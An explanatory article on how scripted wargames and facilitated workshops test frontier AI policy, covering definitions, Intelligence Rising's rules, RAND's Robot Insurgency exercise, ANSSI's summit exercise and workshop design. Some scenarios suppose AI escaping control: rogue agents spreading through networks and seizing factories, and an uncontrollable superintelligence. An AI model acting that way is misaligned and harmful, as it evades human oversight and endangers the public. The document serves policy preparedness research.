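# Scripted wargames and facilitated workshops as tests of frontier AI policy

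## What are scripted wargames and facilitated workshops?

Scripted wargames and facilitated workshops examine a policy by placing people in an invented situation and seeing how they respond. Both are types of scenario exercise, which armed forces and emergency services have long used to check plans and train staff. Since 2017, researchers, officials and AI companies have also used such exercises to rehearse decisions about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

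A government might consider a rule and want to know whether it would work. The rule would apply when a developer, the company that builds a model, finds in testing that its new frontier model can help an unskilled person break into computer networks. The developer would have to tell the regulator and then wait thirty days before release.

The organisers of a scripted exercise would write out the events of the thirty days beforehand: the test result on day 1, a rival's launch on day 10, a leak to the newspapers on day 20. People playing the developer and the regulator would respond to each event, but the rival would launch on day 10 whatever they decided. In a rule-based wargame, a separate team would play the rival and choose whether to launch. If it launched, a rule written in advance would determine how many customers the waiting developer lost. A facilitated workshop is simpler. A facilitator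 describes the test result to a table of engineers, lawyers and officials and asks how each would spend the thirty days. The facilitator then follows the discussion where it goes, and it may well turn to who judges that a capability is dangerous.

In everyday use, "scripted wargame" covers both written events and written rules, which differ greatly. A written event guarantees that the rival launches, while a written rule lets the rival's team decide whether to launch and fixes only what the other teams lose if it does.

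### The basic terms

The scenario is the background story that participants receive at the start. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), it includes the political, economic, legal and other circumstances that led to the crisis. An inject is a piece of news that the organisers give participants during the exercise. Planners of large emergency exercises keep their injects in a master scenario events list. Under the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP, 2020), the exercise doctrine of the US federal emergency agency FEMA, planners decide who sends each inject, which player receives it, what that player should do about it and when. They also keep spare injects for players who fail to react.

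Many exercises divide time into turns, and every team acts in each turn. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes early AI role-plays that typically ran for four to eight turns of one or two years each, so a session covered four to sixteen years of imagined history. A move is a decision that takes effect in the exercise. A team that says "We would probably delay the launch" is giving an opinion, which becomes a move only when the launch is delayed in the exercise and the other teams have to deal with the delay.

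Adjudication means deciding what a move leads to, and the UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four ways of doing it. Suppose the developer releases its model on day 15, in breach of the rule. Under rigid adjudication, a table or a dice roll determines whether the regulator notices. Under free adjudication, an umpire decides from professional judgement and experience. Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire starts from the table's result but can overrule it. Under consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on a result.

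"Facilitator" means different things in different exercises. For the ministry, a facilitator helps players who do not know the rules, so that they can concentrate on their decisions. For FEMA, the facilitator leads a discussion and keeps it moving towards the exercise's objectives. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition between states and AI companies, the facilitator narrates events and also decides the outcomes of most open-ended moves. The results therefore depend heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. Avin and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in the earliest versions of the game and tried to reduce it by keeping up with AI research.

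A run is one complete playing of an exercise by one group. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 runs of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024. No exercise plays out the same way twice, because players make different choices and chance affects events. The ministry warns against drawing false lessons from a single run.

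### Two questions that sort the designs

Exercises differ in what determines the next event and in whether participants make binding moves or only talk. Their names are a poor guide to these differences.

| What settles the next event | Participants make binding moves | Participants only talk |
|---|---|---|
| A script | Decision game with branches written in advance | Scripted tabletop exercise |
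| Rules | Rule-based wargame | (empty) |
| A facilitator | Free-form role-play, seminar game, matrix game | Facilitated workshop in which the situation develops |
| Nobody | (empty) | Facilitated workshop on one unchanging situation, seminar |

Two cells are empty because rules about consequences can't be applied until someone makes a move, and a move only states an intention unless someone decides its result.

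Several formats combine a facilitator with binding moves. In free-form role-play, players act in roles and a facilitator decides what follows. The exercise that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs for policy audiences is roughly of this kind. In a seminar game, experts argue, make decisions and then face the consequences. To an observer it looks just like a workshop, but the ministry quotes Rex Brynen, a political scientist at McGill University, as saying that in a structured discussion of a scenario, participants don't oppose one another and actions have no consequences over time. A matrix game adds a procedure for deciding whether an action succeeds. A player who wants the regulator to block a release must give several specific arguments why the attempt would succeed, other players may argue against it, and after a short, timed debate the umpire gives a result that everybody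 has to accept.

The Day After series from RAND, an American research institute, is the best-known set of scripted exercises based only on discussion. Groups talk through their response to a crisis that the designers wrote in advance.

### Fixed events, fixed rules and mixtures

"Scripted" can mean that an exercise has fixed rules, as chess does, even if no events are planned. It can also mean that the events are fixed, like the alarm in a fire drill, even if there are almost no rules for what the participants' choices lead to. A reader who sees the word in a report on an AI exercise should therefore check whether the participants could have changed what happened next.

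Many exercises, such as Intelligence Rising, combine the two and add discussion. Its designers fixed a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances must come before others, and they track each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power in numbers. But each team also takes two policy actions per turn, and these can be anything the players think of, including actions no table covers, such as nationalising a company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that different facilitators resolved such actions somewhat differently.

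FEMA's larger exercises combine scripting and free action in another way. In a functional exercise, staff respond in real time to a simulated emergency, but controllers use the master list of events to keep the staff's activity within boundaries the planners set beforehand.

Decision games are harder to classify. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe them as the shortest and simplest wargames, in which participants spend an hour or two reading a prompt, answering questions about it and explaining their reasons to the facilitator. The answers usually don't affect the scenario. When they do, they can only lead to outcomes the designer wrote in advance, as in a choose-your-own-adventure book.

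### Where the standard definitions conflict

Connections UK's *Introduction to Wargaming* warns newcomers that practitioners may give "wildly different answers" when asked what a wargame is. The usual starting point is Peter Perla, whose *The Art of Wargaming* appeared in 1990. His definition, as reproduced by the Naval Postgraduate School, is a model or simulation of warfare that uses no actual forces and "whose sequence of events affects and is in turn affected by the decisions" of players on opposing sides. Perla had given nearly the same wording in 1985 with Raymond Barrett. By 2007, according to the Canadian website OpAnalytics, he had dropped the opposing sides because the phrase suggested a contest between two players. That revision makes the definition easier to apply to AI policy, where the parties include a developer, its rivals, a regulator and the deployers who use the model,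 rather than two opposing armies.

The hardest part of Perla's definition to meet is that players' decisions must affect events. If the rival launches on day 10 whatever the players do, the launch may influence their decisions, but they can't change it. An exercise with fixed events is therefore not a wargame by Perla's definition, even if it looks like one.

The UK Ministry of Defence agrees with Perla. NATO defines a war game as a simulation of a military operation that uses specific rules, data, methods and procedures. The ministry chose a different working definition because NATO's leaves out the players' decisions, so a computer simulation with no players could meet it. But the ministry doesn't apply its own definition consistently. Its handbook's list of wargame variants includes a scale that runs from an open-ended narrative to "pre-determined, pre-scripted events", and the scripted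 end doesn't meet the working definition. Elsewhere in the handbook, the ministry advises designers of training games not to predetermine events too much.

FEMA sorts discussion-based exercises into four classes. A seminar introduces people to a plan or policy, mostly through lectures. A workshop produces something, and FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a page from its training course, gives new operating procedures and mutual aid agreements as examples. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through the problems a scenario raises. A game is structured play in which one or more teams make decisions under clear rules and explore the consequences.

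FEMA allows the consequences of players' actions in a game to be "either pre-scripted or decided dynamically". Whether this contradicts Perla depends on the script. Players' decisions still affect events, within limits, if each choice has its own written consequence, but not if every choice leads to the same next event. FEMA's wording lets both count as games. FEMA still uses these classes, and in June 2026 it asked for public comment on the programme's documentation in the Federal Register notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

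The labels also overlap, which can mislead, and a reader can infer little about a session's format from the word "tabletop". FEMA's workshop needs no scenario. A facilitated workshop in AI policy has an invented crisis and a discussion leader, so it is closer to FEMA's tabletop exercise. Intelligence Rising is also called a tabletop exercise, though FEMA would surely class it as a game. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* uses the same label for its sessions with senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

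Perla's test is useful even to someone who doesn't care what counts as a wargame, because whether a release rule works depends on how the parties react to it and to each other. For example, a developer might wait, a rival might see this and speed up, and the regulator might then respond by granting an exemption. In an exercise where decisions change events, teams can produce such a chain by reacting to one another. If events are fixed, the organisers must guess the chain and write it down beforehand, and participants can at most object that the guess was wrong.

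### What an exercise is for

The same design can serve different purposes. Elizabeth Bartels, who co-directs RAND's Center for Gaming, divides games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise.

System exploration games draw out how experts understand a problem and how they think it may develop. A game about the thirty-day rule might reveal that the developer's engineers expect the regulator to repeat their tests, while the regulator expects only to read a report. Alternative conditions games compare decisions made under different circumstances. For example, some groups might play with a thirty-day wait and others with ten days or none. In an innovation game, participants look for options that break with current practice, such as a release to a few vetted customers during the wait. In an evaluation game, the organisers judge what participants did against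 a standard, such as whether the developer gave the regulator everything the rule requires.

The ministry recounts a business game that comes close to the alternative conditions type. At the end of the Cold War, the American arms manufacturer FMC commissioned a game to assess a merger with a division of General Dynamics. The players could not strike a deal and concluded that a division of Harsco would make a better partner. FMC's head, who had backed the original merger for two years, kept demanding that they reconsider. So the team repeated the game several times with different starting assumptions, but the outcome stayed the same.

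In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels told sponsors that broad, open questions tend to produce topics for later analysis, while focused ones tend to produce more specific hypotheses. Neither is a forecast. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, who are building an open archive of wargames, likewise say that games are valuable for understanding the choices that led to an outcome and do not predict what will happen in a crisis.

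Bartels's four types all collect information, but many exercises are meant to change the people who take part. Lawfare lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the three main uses of wargaming, and the ministry separates training games, for "learning", from analytical games, for "discovery". The boundary is not rigid, but the ministry cites 1966 advice from Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College to choose either decision-making experience or decision-making information as the main aim.

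A wargame run as a test is meant to find out whether a plan is any good. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month wargame of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected 42 vessels to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days. In the game, only 22 transports were operating by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. This finding would have been useful even if the players had learned nothing. Between 1942 and 1945, the Royal Navy's Western Approaches Tactical Unit combined testing with training. Its staff first used a game to work out how German submarines were attacking convoys at night, then ran courses based on it for officers about to go on escort duty.

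Training and testing require organisers to run the session differently. A trainer may soften very bad luck so that the class still reaches the lesson. In a test, doing so can hide a flaw in the plan, and the ministry cautions that nudging results towards the average can hide evidence of how badly a plan copes with chance. Bartels quotes guidance on officer education that calls for games with "multiple sets and repetitions". Repetition is sensible for learning, but a player who already knows about the leak on day 20 is a poor subject for a test of how companies handle leaks.

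In emergency exercises, "testing" often means testing people against a plan. FEMA's evaluators compare what participants do in a functional exercise with established plans, policies and procedures. If a developer's staff notify the regulator on time and fill in every form, the exercise shows that they know the procedure, but not whether thirty days is long enough to examine the model.

ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026) announces a UN-backed conference session in July 2026. For that session, Auracelle AI Governance Labs and Bath Spa University claimed that tabletop exercises rehearse chains of decisions, that no equivalent method existed for governance frameworks themselves, and that their wargame fills the gap. The distinction between rehearsing decisions and testing frameworks is sound, but the claim of novelty is much weaker. FEMA lists recommended policy revisions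 among the outcomes of an ordinary tabletop exercise, and Bartels published her work on games for policy analysis in 2020.

The purposes can overlap in practice, as they do in Intelligence Rising. In 2020, Avin and colleagues gave the game two aims, to train AI developers and policy professionals and to explore possible futures. Four years later, its designers described it as mainly a teaching game that is also useful for exploration. Its results deserve some caution because they are observations from teaching sessions run by the game's own designers.

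### A short history

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer, von Reisswitz, and his son wrote instructions for representing tactical manoeuvres. In 1824 they demonstrated their *Kriegsspiel*, German for wargame, to General von Müffling, the chief of the general staff, who recommended it to the whole army. Their game was a rigid Kriegsspiel, which used tables and dice to determine the results of combat. In the 1870s, officers who found the tables slow and cumbersome had an experienced umpire make most of those rulings, an approach known as free Kriegsspiel. RAND social scientists, among them Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, applied the free approach to diplomacy in the 1950s. In their political games, players acted for governments, and referees judged what those governments could plausibly do.

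Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute tried out the first AI role-play in the Intelligence Rising line in July 2017, with Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. For two years the game stayed free-form, and players chose their own roles and actions. It ran at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. The sessions covered subjects from espionage to AI and religion, but this variety made it hard to find patterns across them. In September 2019 a design workshop in Oxford produced a tabletop version with set teams, a technology tree and numerical resources. The game thus became more structured, whereas Kriegsspiel had moved from tables towards judgement.

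## How does a scripted wargame run?

An exercise with fixed events is the easier kind to run, because the organisers finish most of the work before anyone arrives. In a recent example, RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a huge cyberattack on the United States turns out to come from AI agents (programs that act on their own) that nobody controls any longer. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs that RAND held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Intelligence Rising, the game about AI competition, has fixed rules instead, and the players' moves create the events.

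### Fixed events: Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency is one of a series of exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. Smith and colleagues doubt that the US government can prepare for AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because the effects could be very large and nobody knows what form they will take. They expect policy to develop through crises instead. The exercises therefore explore which facts officials would need to establish in a crisis, which capabilities they would wish they had and which plans they would want already written.

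The series follows the Day After format, an older RAND method. A group faces a crisis in the first turn and a later stage of the same crisis in the second. In some sessions, the group then considers what someone could have done beforehand to prevent or soften it. A session takes two hours and participants don't need to prepare, so RAND can repeat it with many different groups.

Between ten and 16 people play members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who has called the meeting. This role suits a facilitator because a real National Security Advisor would also ask for everybody's view and keep the meeting moving. The role-play is light, so someone playing the Treasury secretary would speak for the Treasury's interests but wouldn't have to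 imitate any real secretary.

Smith and colleagues' figures add up to 50 participants: seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely across the four groups. The fourth group was all current and former officials. The third had only one current or former official, and nine of its twelve members were junior analysts, so its discussion is weaker evidence of how a real cabinet committee would behave.

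The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants assume technology and world politics are much as they are today, except where the scenario specifies a change. In the first turn, the committee receives intelligence reports and news of an attack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the committee and answers its questions. The members then discuss their objectives and the courses of action their fictional staff have prepared, and recommend a response to the president. The options under discussion include military action against states that may be involved and a shutdown of digital systems.

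The second turn begins a week later in the story. Investigators have traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. The agents have no known motive and don't communicate. The committee gets this news whatever it recommended in the first turn, so the agents have spread even if the group wanted to shut down networks at once, and no war has started even if it wanted to confront China. After another expert briefing, the committee discusses what to do now. The facilitator then asks the participants to judge their first response.

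### From discussion to findings

The committee's recommendations have no consequences, so the exercise's main product is the discussion. A notetaker records the issues participants struggle with, the capabilities they want and the playbooks (written plans for who does what in a crisis) they would need, as well as needs they imply but don't state. Afterwards, RAND analysts who watched the session review the notes, look for the judgements the group's decisions depended on and compare the runs.

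In every run, for example, participants wanted to shut down vehicles and robots that might be infected, but doubted that the government could do it. One key issue the analysts recorded was what options exist for shutting down particular systems rather than all of them. From this they derived the capability to carry out a targeted shutdown with the companies that build and operate the machines, including foreign ones. The matching playbook would explain how to do this without catastrophic effects on residents. Capabilities and playbooks depend on the analysts as well as the players, because several capabilities could address the same worry.

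Participants' choices depended most on who the attacker was. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Because a government could hardly mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation, participants asked for ways to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was behind it, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

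The script helped produce this finding because it withheld the attacker's identity throughout the first turn, so every group was bound to spend time on the question. The conflict between the responses is more informative, because participants could have settled on one cautious response to every suspect. However, the scenario may have contributed to this conflict too, since it had already raised the possibility of military action against a state.

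Many of the other findings concern what the government would lack. Participants wanted to analyse the hostile AI quickly, but noted that most people with the skills to do so work for private companies. Some suggested building a government team, and others suggested quickly partnering with AI developers. The groups had no list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks the government needed to coordinate its response.

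All four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI but were unsure how, and their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also all wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before any crisis. Two groups considered how the public would react. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group settled this, but both agreed the government would need a plan for communicating with the public.

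These are mostly lists of things participants wished for. The runs didn't test whether a targeted shutdown would work or whether China would answer a call. Smith and colleagues propose further runs in which participants can trace the attack quickly, start with better-protected infrastructure or criticise a draft playbook. RAND could compare those runs with the first four to learn whether a capability changes what a committee recommends. The comparison would be a little rough because the researchers slightly changed the scenario and the courses of action between the first four runs to sharpen the discussion.

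### A hidden script for 200 players

The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, used fixed events with a much larger group on 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. According to ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with 50 facilitators and observers, and more than 70 companies were involved. The agency believed that AI and cybersecurity specialists didn't work together enough. It wanted them to share good practice, identify security measures and explore ways to exchange information after a serious incident.

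The facilitators worked from ANSSI slides marked "Do not distribute to the players", which laid out a story in three phases, timed at 2:30, 4:00 and 5:00 p.m. A fictional AI supplier had two fictional customers, a financial company and an airport. The trouble began out of sight at the supplier and reached the customers later, when confidential data leaked and a false alarm led to the evacuation of the airport. The storyline had no branches for a group that reacted unusually well or badly. The connection between the two customers' problems could surprise players only if they hadn't seen the script, so secrecy mattered more than in an exercise that gives players all the facts at the start.

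Participants discussed eleven guiding questions, including how an organisation chooses a model, how it would notice an attack and what it would do first. ANSSI published the answers in an annex, *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices*. As a first response, participants broadly recommended disconnecting a compromised system from the internet but leaving it switched on, so that investigators could still examine the evidence.

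A more specific problem was how a supplier could fix a flaw in a model that its customers had already deployed. Suppliers of ordinary software can usually send out a corrected version, but a correction to an AI model may interfere with changes a customer has made by fine-tuning it, or training it further for its own purposes. Participants discussed stronger filters around the model, temporary replacement by a corrected version, and targeted changes to its parameters with clear instructions for customers. They also wanted security alerts that data scientists could understand, since the people who maintain models often have no background in cybersecurity.

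ANSSI grouped the resulting recommendations under governance, protection, defence and resilience, and said that they did not commit the participants or the organisers. The recommendations reflect the views of a large and well-informed group, but the exercise did not test them. The agency also released the exercise materials in English, so other organisations can run the same events with their own staff.

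### Why Intelligence Rising acquired rules

Intelligence Rising started with much less structure than the RAND or ANSSI exercises. In one free-form session, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, while the facilitator decided how technology progressed and what the players' actions led to. The session ended with a summary of the world in 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, but a universal basic income kept most people content. AGI apparently existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%. China was preparing to build a small city on Mars. With a different facilitator, the same actions could have led to a very different outcome.

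Avin and colleagues added rules partly because the games depended on the facilitator and patterns across sessions were hard to find. They had also become interested in particular questions. How would a company divide its effort between risky basic research and products that make money now? When would a team keep its research secret, and how would others react if they suspected it? Would a government pay for the harm that its own leading company caused? In free play these questions might not come up. The new rules were meant to raise them in every game and make the answers easier to compare.

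Avin and colleagues describe a 2019 version for eight players in four teams of two. The US team was the president and the secretary of defense, and the Chinese team was the president and the minister of national defence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Chinese company Tencent each had a chief executive and the head of an AI laboratory. Each player received one sheet about their organisation and another about their character. Giving teammates separate roles allowed alliances between people at different companies, such as the heads of the two laboratories.

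### How a turn works

The teams negotiate at the start of each turn, then commit to their orders without knowing what the others have chosen, so no team can wait to see what its rival does. The facilitator then resolves all the orders together. A team can also keep any of its orders secret, and the facilitator resolves those privately.

A team's orders have two parts, the first of which is its choice of two open-ended policy actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that this limit is meant to make attention scarce. A president who uses one action on a treaty and the other on sanctions has none left for regulating AI at home.

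Second, the team divides its AI talent, a fixed number of units representing skilled researchers, between research and products. The technology tree limits which advances it can pursue. Products have their own requirements and change the numbers in the game, which gives a team a reason to pause research and use technology it already has. The facilitator or the players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project, so adding talent improves the odds of success but doesn't guarantee it.

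Policy actions can change a team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power, and the facilitator uses these numbers to judge whether later actions succeed. Another number, "world chaos", measures global instability. It rises when AI causes harm and when excitement about AI distracts governments from problems such as inequality and climate change.

The following turn uses these rules, but its orders, numbers and dice rule are invented. In this example, a project succeeds if at least one of its dice shows a six. Alphabet has five units of talent, Tencent has four and each government has one.

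| Team | Policy actions | Use of talent |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Require a thirty-day wait before any frontier model is released; propose a treaty on testing | 1 on a cyberdefence product |
| Chinese government | Break into Alphabet's network (secret); lend money to Tencent | 1 on a cyberdefence product |
| Alphabet | Lobby Congress against new AI rules; offer jobs to Tencent's researchers (secret) | 4 on the next technology (secret); 1 on a product |
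| Tencent | Publish its safety tests; raise its researchers' pay | 3 on the next technology; 1 on a product |

Alphabet puts four dice into research, which gives it a chance of 1 − (5/6)⁴, or about 52%, of reaching the next technology. A fifth die would have raised this to 60%, but Alphabet chose a 17% chance of a new product instead. Tencent's three dice give it a 42% chance of reaching the same technology. Alphabet rolls 2, 6, 3 and 5 and succeeds, and the facilitator tells only Alphabet. Tencent rolls 1, 4 and 4 and fails, but it completes its product. Alphabet and both governments fail to complete theirs.

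For the policy actions, the facilitator starts with the tracked resources. The US government has a soft power of 6 and Alphabet has 5. The facilitator decides that Congress passes the thirty-day wait but exempts products already on sale, and that the political fight reduces the government's soft power to 5. The Chinese government has a cyber power of 7 and Alphabet has 5, so the facilitator lets the break-in succeed and the Chinese team learns about the new technology.

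Alphabet's job offers fail because Tencent happened to raise its researchers' pay in the same turn. Tencent's budget still grows from 7 to 10, since the new product and the loan add two points each and the pay rise costs one. Its published safety tests raise its soft power from 3 to 4. The treaty proposal stays open for the next round of negotiation.

At the start of the next turn, the Chinese government knows that Alphabet has made a breakthrough, but the US government does not, even though its own rule will delay the release. Alphabet can tell US officials and ask for an exemption, or keep quiet. The Chinese government can pass what it knows to Tencent. This situation resulted from orders that four teams gave separately, a lucky roll and two judgements by the facilitator, rather than from a scriptwriter's plan.

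### What the rules leave to the facilitator

Any facilitator would have read the dice in the invented turn the same way. But the exemption for products already on sale was the facilitator's judgement, and another facilitator might have let the lobbying defeat the rule altogether. In the real games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, facilitators also differed in how they decided whether an advanced AI system was safe, an important ruling in a game about catastrophic risk. They discussed their experiences and made small changes to the rules, so their methods probably became more similar over time.

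In the first structured games, Avin and colleagues also saw some players work around the rules by inventing products that had no card or setting up new organisations during play. Others found the technology tree overwhelming and chose their research at random, or took the first option that seemed good enough. The designers thought people might face the same difficulty in reality if AI progress becomes fast and unpredictable, but they accepted that the game was partly the cause.

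In those early games, cooperation on safety was often necessary for every team to reach a good outcome, and it was easier when it began early or when the teams recognised a common threat. Yet in almost every game, the players kept putting all the resources they could spare into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had caused instability. This choice is hard to interpret because talent in the game is useful only for AI research and products, so a team that wants to slow down must leave its researchers idle or move them to products.

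The designers changed the game again when the pandemic forced it online in 2020. They gave each team formal victory conditions and added conditions under which everybody loses. They also reduced the technology tree to two lanes, one for language and models of the world and the other for AI systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. AI products could now create "concerns", prewritten harmful effects that players might be able to reduce. A "policy tree", added in 2023, drew on new research on governing frontier AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with that tree from their analysis of 43 runs.

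The designers assumed that companies race ahead and create concerns unless governments regulate or plan ahead early, and they built the game to work that way. They then observed that governments in most games fell behind and adopted policies mainly in reaction to problems. The players were responsible for acting late, but the designers had decided beforehand that acting late would have bad consequences. The result is useful for teaching officials about that danger, but it is much weaker as evidence that real governments will fall behind.

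### The data that remain

The notes from an exercise with fixed events are fairly easy to compare because each group responds to much the same news. According to the notes from the four runs of Robot Insurgency, all four groups wanted a back channel to China, two discussed the public's reaction, and one raised the need for secure communications. These counts depend on what the notetakers wrote down, and it is hard to tell why a topic is missing. The other three groups may have thought secure communications unimportant or run out of time.

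ANSSI's annex contains less detail about individual groups. It combines the discussions into one answer for each guiding question and mostly reports the points on which participants agreed. For example, it reports that customers and suppliers need clearer responsibilities for fixing a flawed model, but not whether the suppliers and customers at the exercise wanted the same division of responsibility. The annex also lists 250 participants, apparently because it includes the 50 facilitators and observers.

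A rule-based game can leave a record of causes and effects. Someone with the orders, dice rolls and resource numbers from the invented turn could trace the US government's ignorance back to Alphabet's secret research. Comparing games is harder, because different groups create different situations. A researcher interested in the thirty-day wait might read the records of ten games and find that only two teams proposed it.

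In practice, the published analysis of Intelligence Rising is based on a much more limited record. After each game, its facilitator was supposed to complete a form recording the date, place, type of group, any changes to the format, and the main events. The facilitator was also supposed to note on the form how prominent eleven themes had been, including espionage, military threats and competition for researchers. Facilitators completed the form for 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote a report for the client for about a quarter of the games.

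Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, summarised each facilitator's forms to help them remember their games. The three facilitators then separately listed answers to three broad questions, including which storylines and player behaviours had recurred, and together sorted their answers into groups on a shared online board. This procedure was more careful than an informal conversation, but the facilitators had designed the game together and regularly exchanged lessons from it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their conclusions are also recollections of what happened often, rather than counts of teams' moves.

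According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a web page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, participants also complete surveys before and after an exercise, and the organisers add their own observations and the facilitator's assessment. The surveys can help establish whether playing changed people's views about AI, a sensible thing to measure in a game designed mainly for teaching. A researcher would still need a record of the teams' orders to find out how a release rule affected their decisions.

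## How does a facilitated workshop run?

The results of a facilitated workshop depend on who is in the room, what they read beforehand, who gets to speak and what the notetaker writes down, because there are no dice or resource numbers to settle arguments. Three recent workshops show how organisers handle these factors.

Threshold 2030 was a conference on AI's effects on the economy. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, hosted it with the forecasting platform Metaculus and later published a *Conference Report*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop on national security with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the workshop and its results. The third workshop covered AI in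 the systems governments use to command nuclear weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) contains its scenarios and questions.

| Workshop | Participants | Length | Scenarios | Published material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 2030, Boston, October 2024 | 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters | Two days | Three levels of AI capability in 2030 | Individual writing, five economic models, forecasts |
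| National security, Ottawa, March 2025 | About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives | One day | Five AI futures for 2030 | Recommendations and a summary of the discussions |
| Nuclear command, Washington, April 2025 | More than 60 officials, technical experts and civil society representatives | One day | Four worlds with different AI use and rules | Scenarios and 18 discussion questions |

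### Choosing and briefing participants

Organisers mix professions so that participants don't all overlook the same things. If only a developer's staff discussed the thirty-day release rule, they could say how long their own tests take but not whether the regulator has anyone able to check them. The Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* announced a July 2026 workshop on AI and the economy, with a guest list of union leaders and people from industry and civil society. Unions are likely to know things about layoffs and retraining that economists and AI companies don't.

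In a mixed group, people may also hold back in front of those with authority over them. A junior analyst may not want to contradict the head of her department, and a company may not want to admit a weakness in front of its regulator. The Ottawa workshop used the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule protects speakers from being named outside the workshop but does little for someone whose boss is at the same table, so a facilitator may put the two in different groups.

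A briefing gives participants a shared starting point, so they don't spend the morning on definitions. The organisers in Ottawa sent a background paper in advance. They built their scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how close together they are. In the first scenario, AI stalls at roughly its present level. In the second, it does many computer tasks as well as people but falls short of AGI. The other three involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. In one of these, rival companies or states control several ASIs. In another, one company or state controls the only ASI. In the last, nobody can control ASI.

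Facilitators also have to stop participants from "fighting the scenario", or arguing that it would never happen. The Institute for Security and Technology asked its participants not to do this and to suspend disbelief within reason. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider it highly unrealistic that people could reliably control an ASI by 2030, but two of their scenarios assume it. That assumption let the groups discuss who should hold such power, a question they might never have reached if they had argued about whether such control was possible.

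The instruction has a drawback, because an objection to the scenario may be the most useful thing an expert has to offer. The nuclear workshop handled this well by requiring each group to name the eight to ten decisions or events that would need to happen before 2030 for its assigned world to emerge, and to say which uses of AI were missing from that world. A group that can't find a believable path to its scenario has criticised it while still taking part.

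The choice of scenarios limits what a workshop can find. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately left out largely favourable futures. It was prepared quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with advice from over 70 experts, and the office published an updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. In Ottawa, the organisers chose scenarios that would bring out neglected risks. Their main conclusion was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. The discussions can support this conclusion by showing how much damage an unprepared government would suffer, but not by showing that ASI is likely, since the organisers had asked participants to assume it.

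### Writing before talking

On the first day of Threshold 2030, participants wrote down what they expected to happen to jobs, prices, inequality and government in each scenario. They worked independently and produced over 100 pages. Collecting written answers first gives quiet people a say and records each person's view before others can influence it.

Psychologists have found good reasons for this precaution. In experiments that Solomon Asch published in 1956, 123 students judged which of three lines matched a fourth. Each student sat with a group of Asch's assistants, who on most rounds all gave the same wrong answer aloud. The students gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time on those rounds, though people judging alone almost never made a mistake. Errors were much rarer when students could write their answers privately. AI policy questions are harder than comparing lines, and following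 a colleague who knows more can be sensible. But when people agree aloud, a facilitator can't tell whether they reached that view independently or followed someone else.

The first speaker can also have too much influence. Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff reported in 2009 that small groups of students solving mathematics problems settled on the first answer anyone proposed 94% of the time. Dominant members made more suggestions, and the others saw them as more competent, although they were no better at mathematics.

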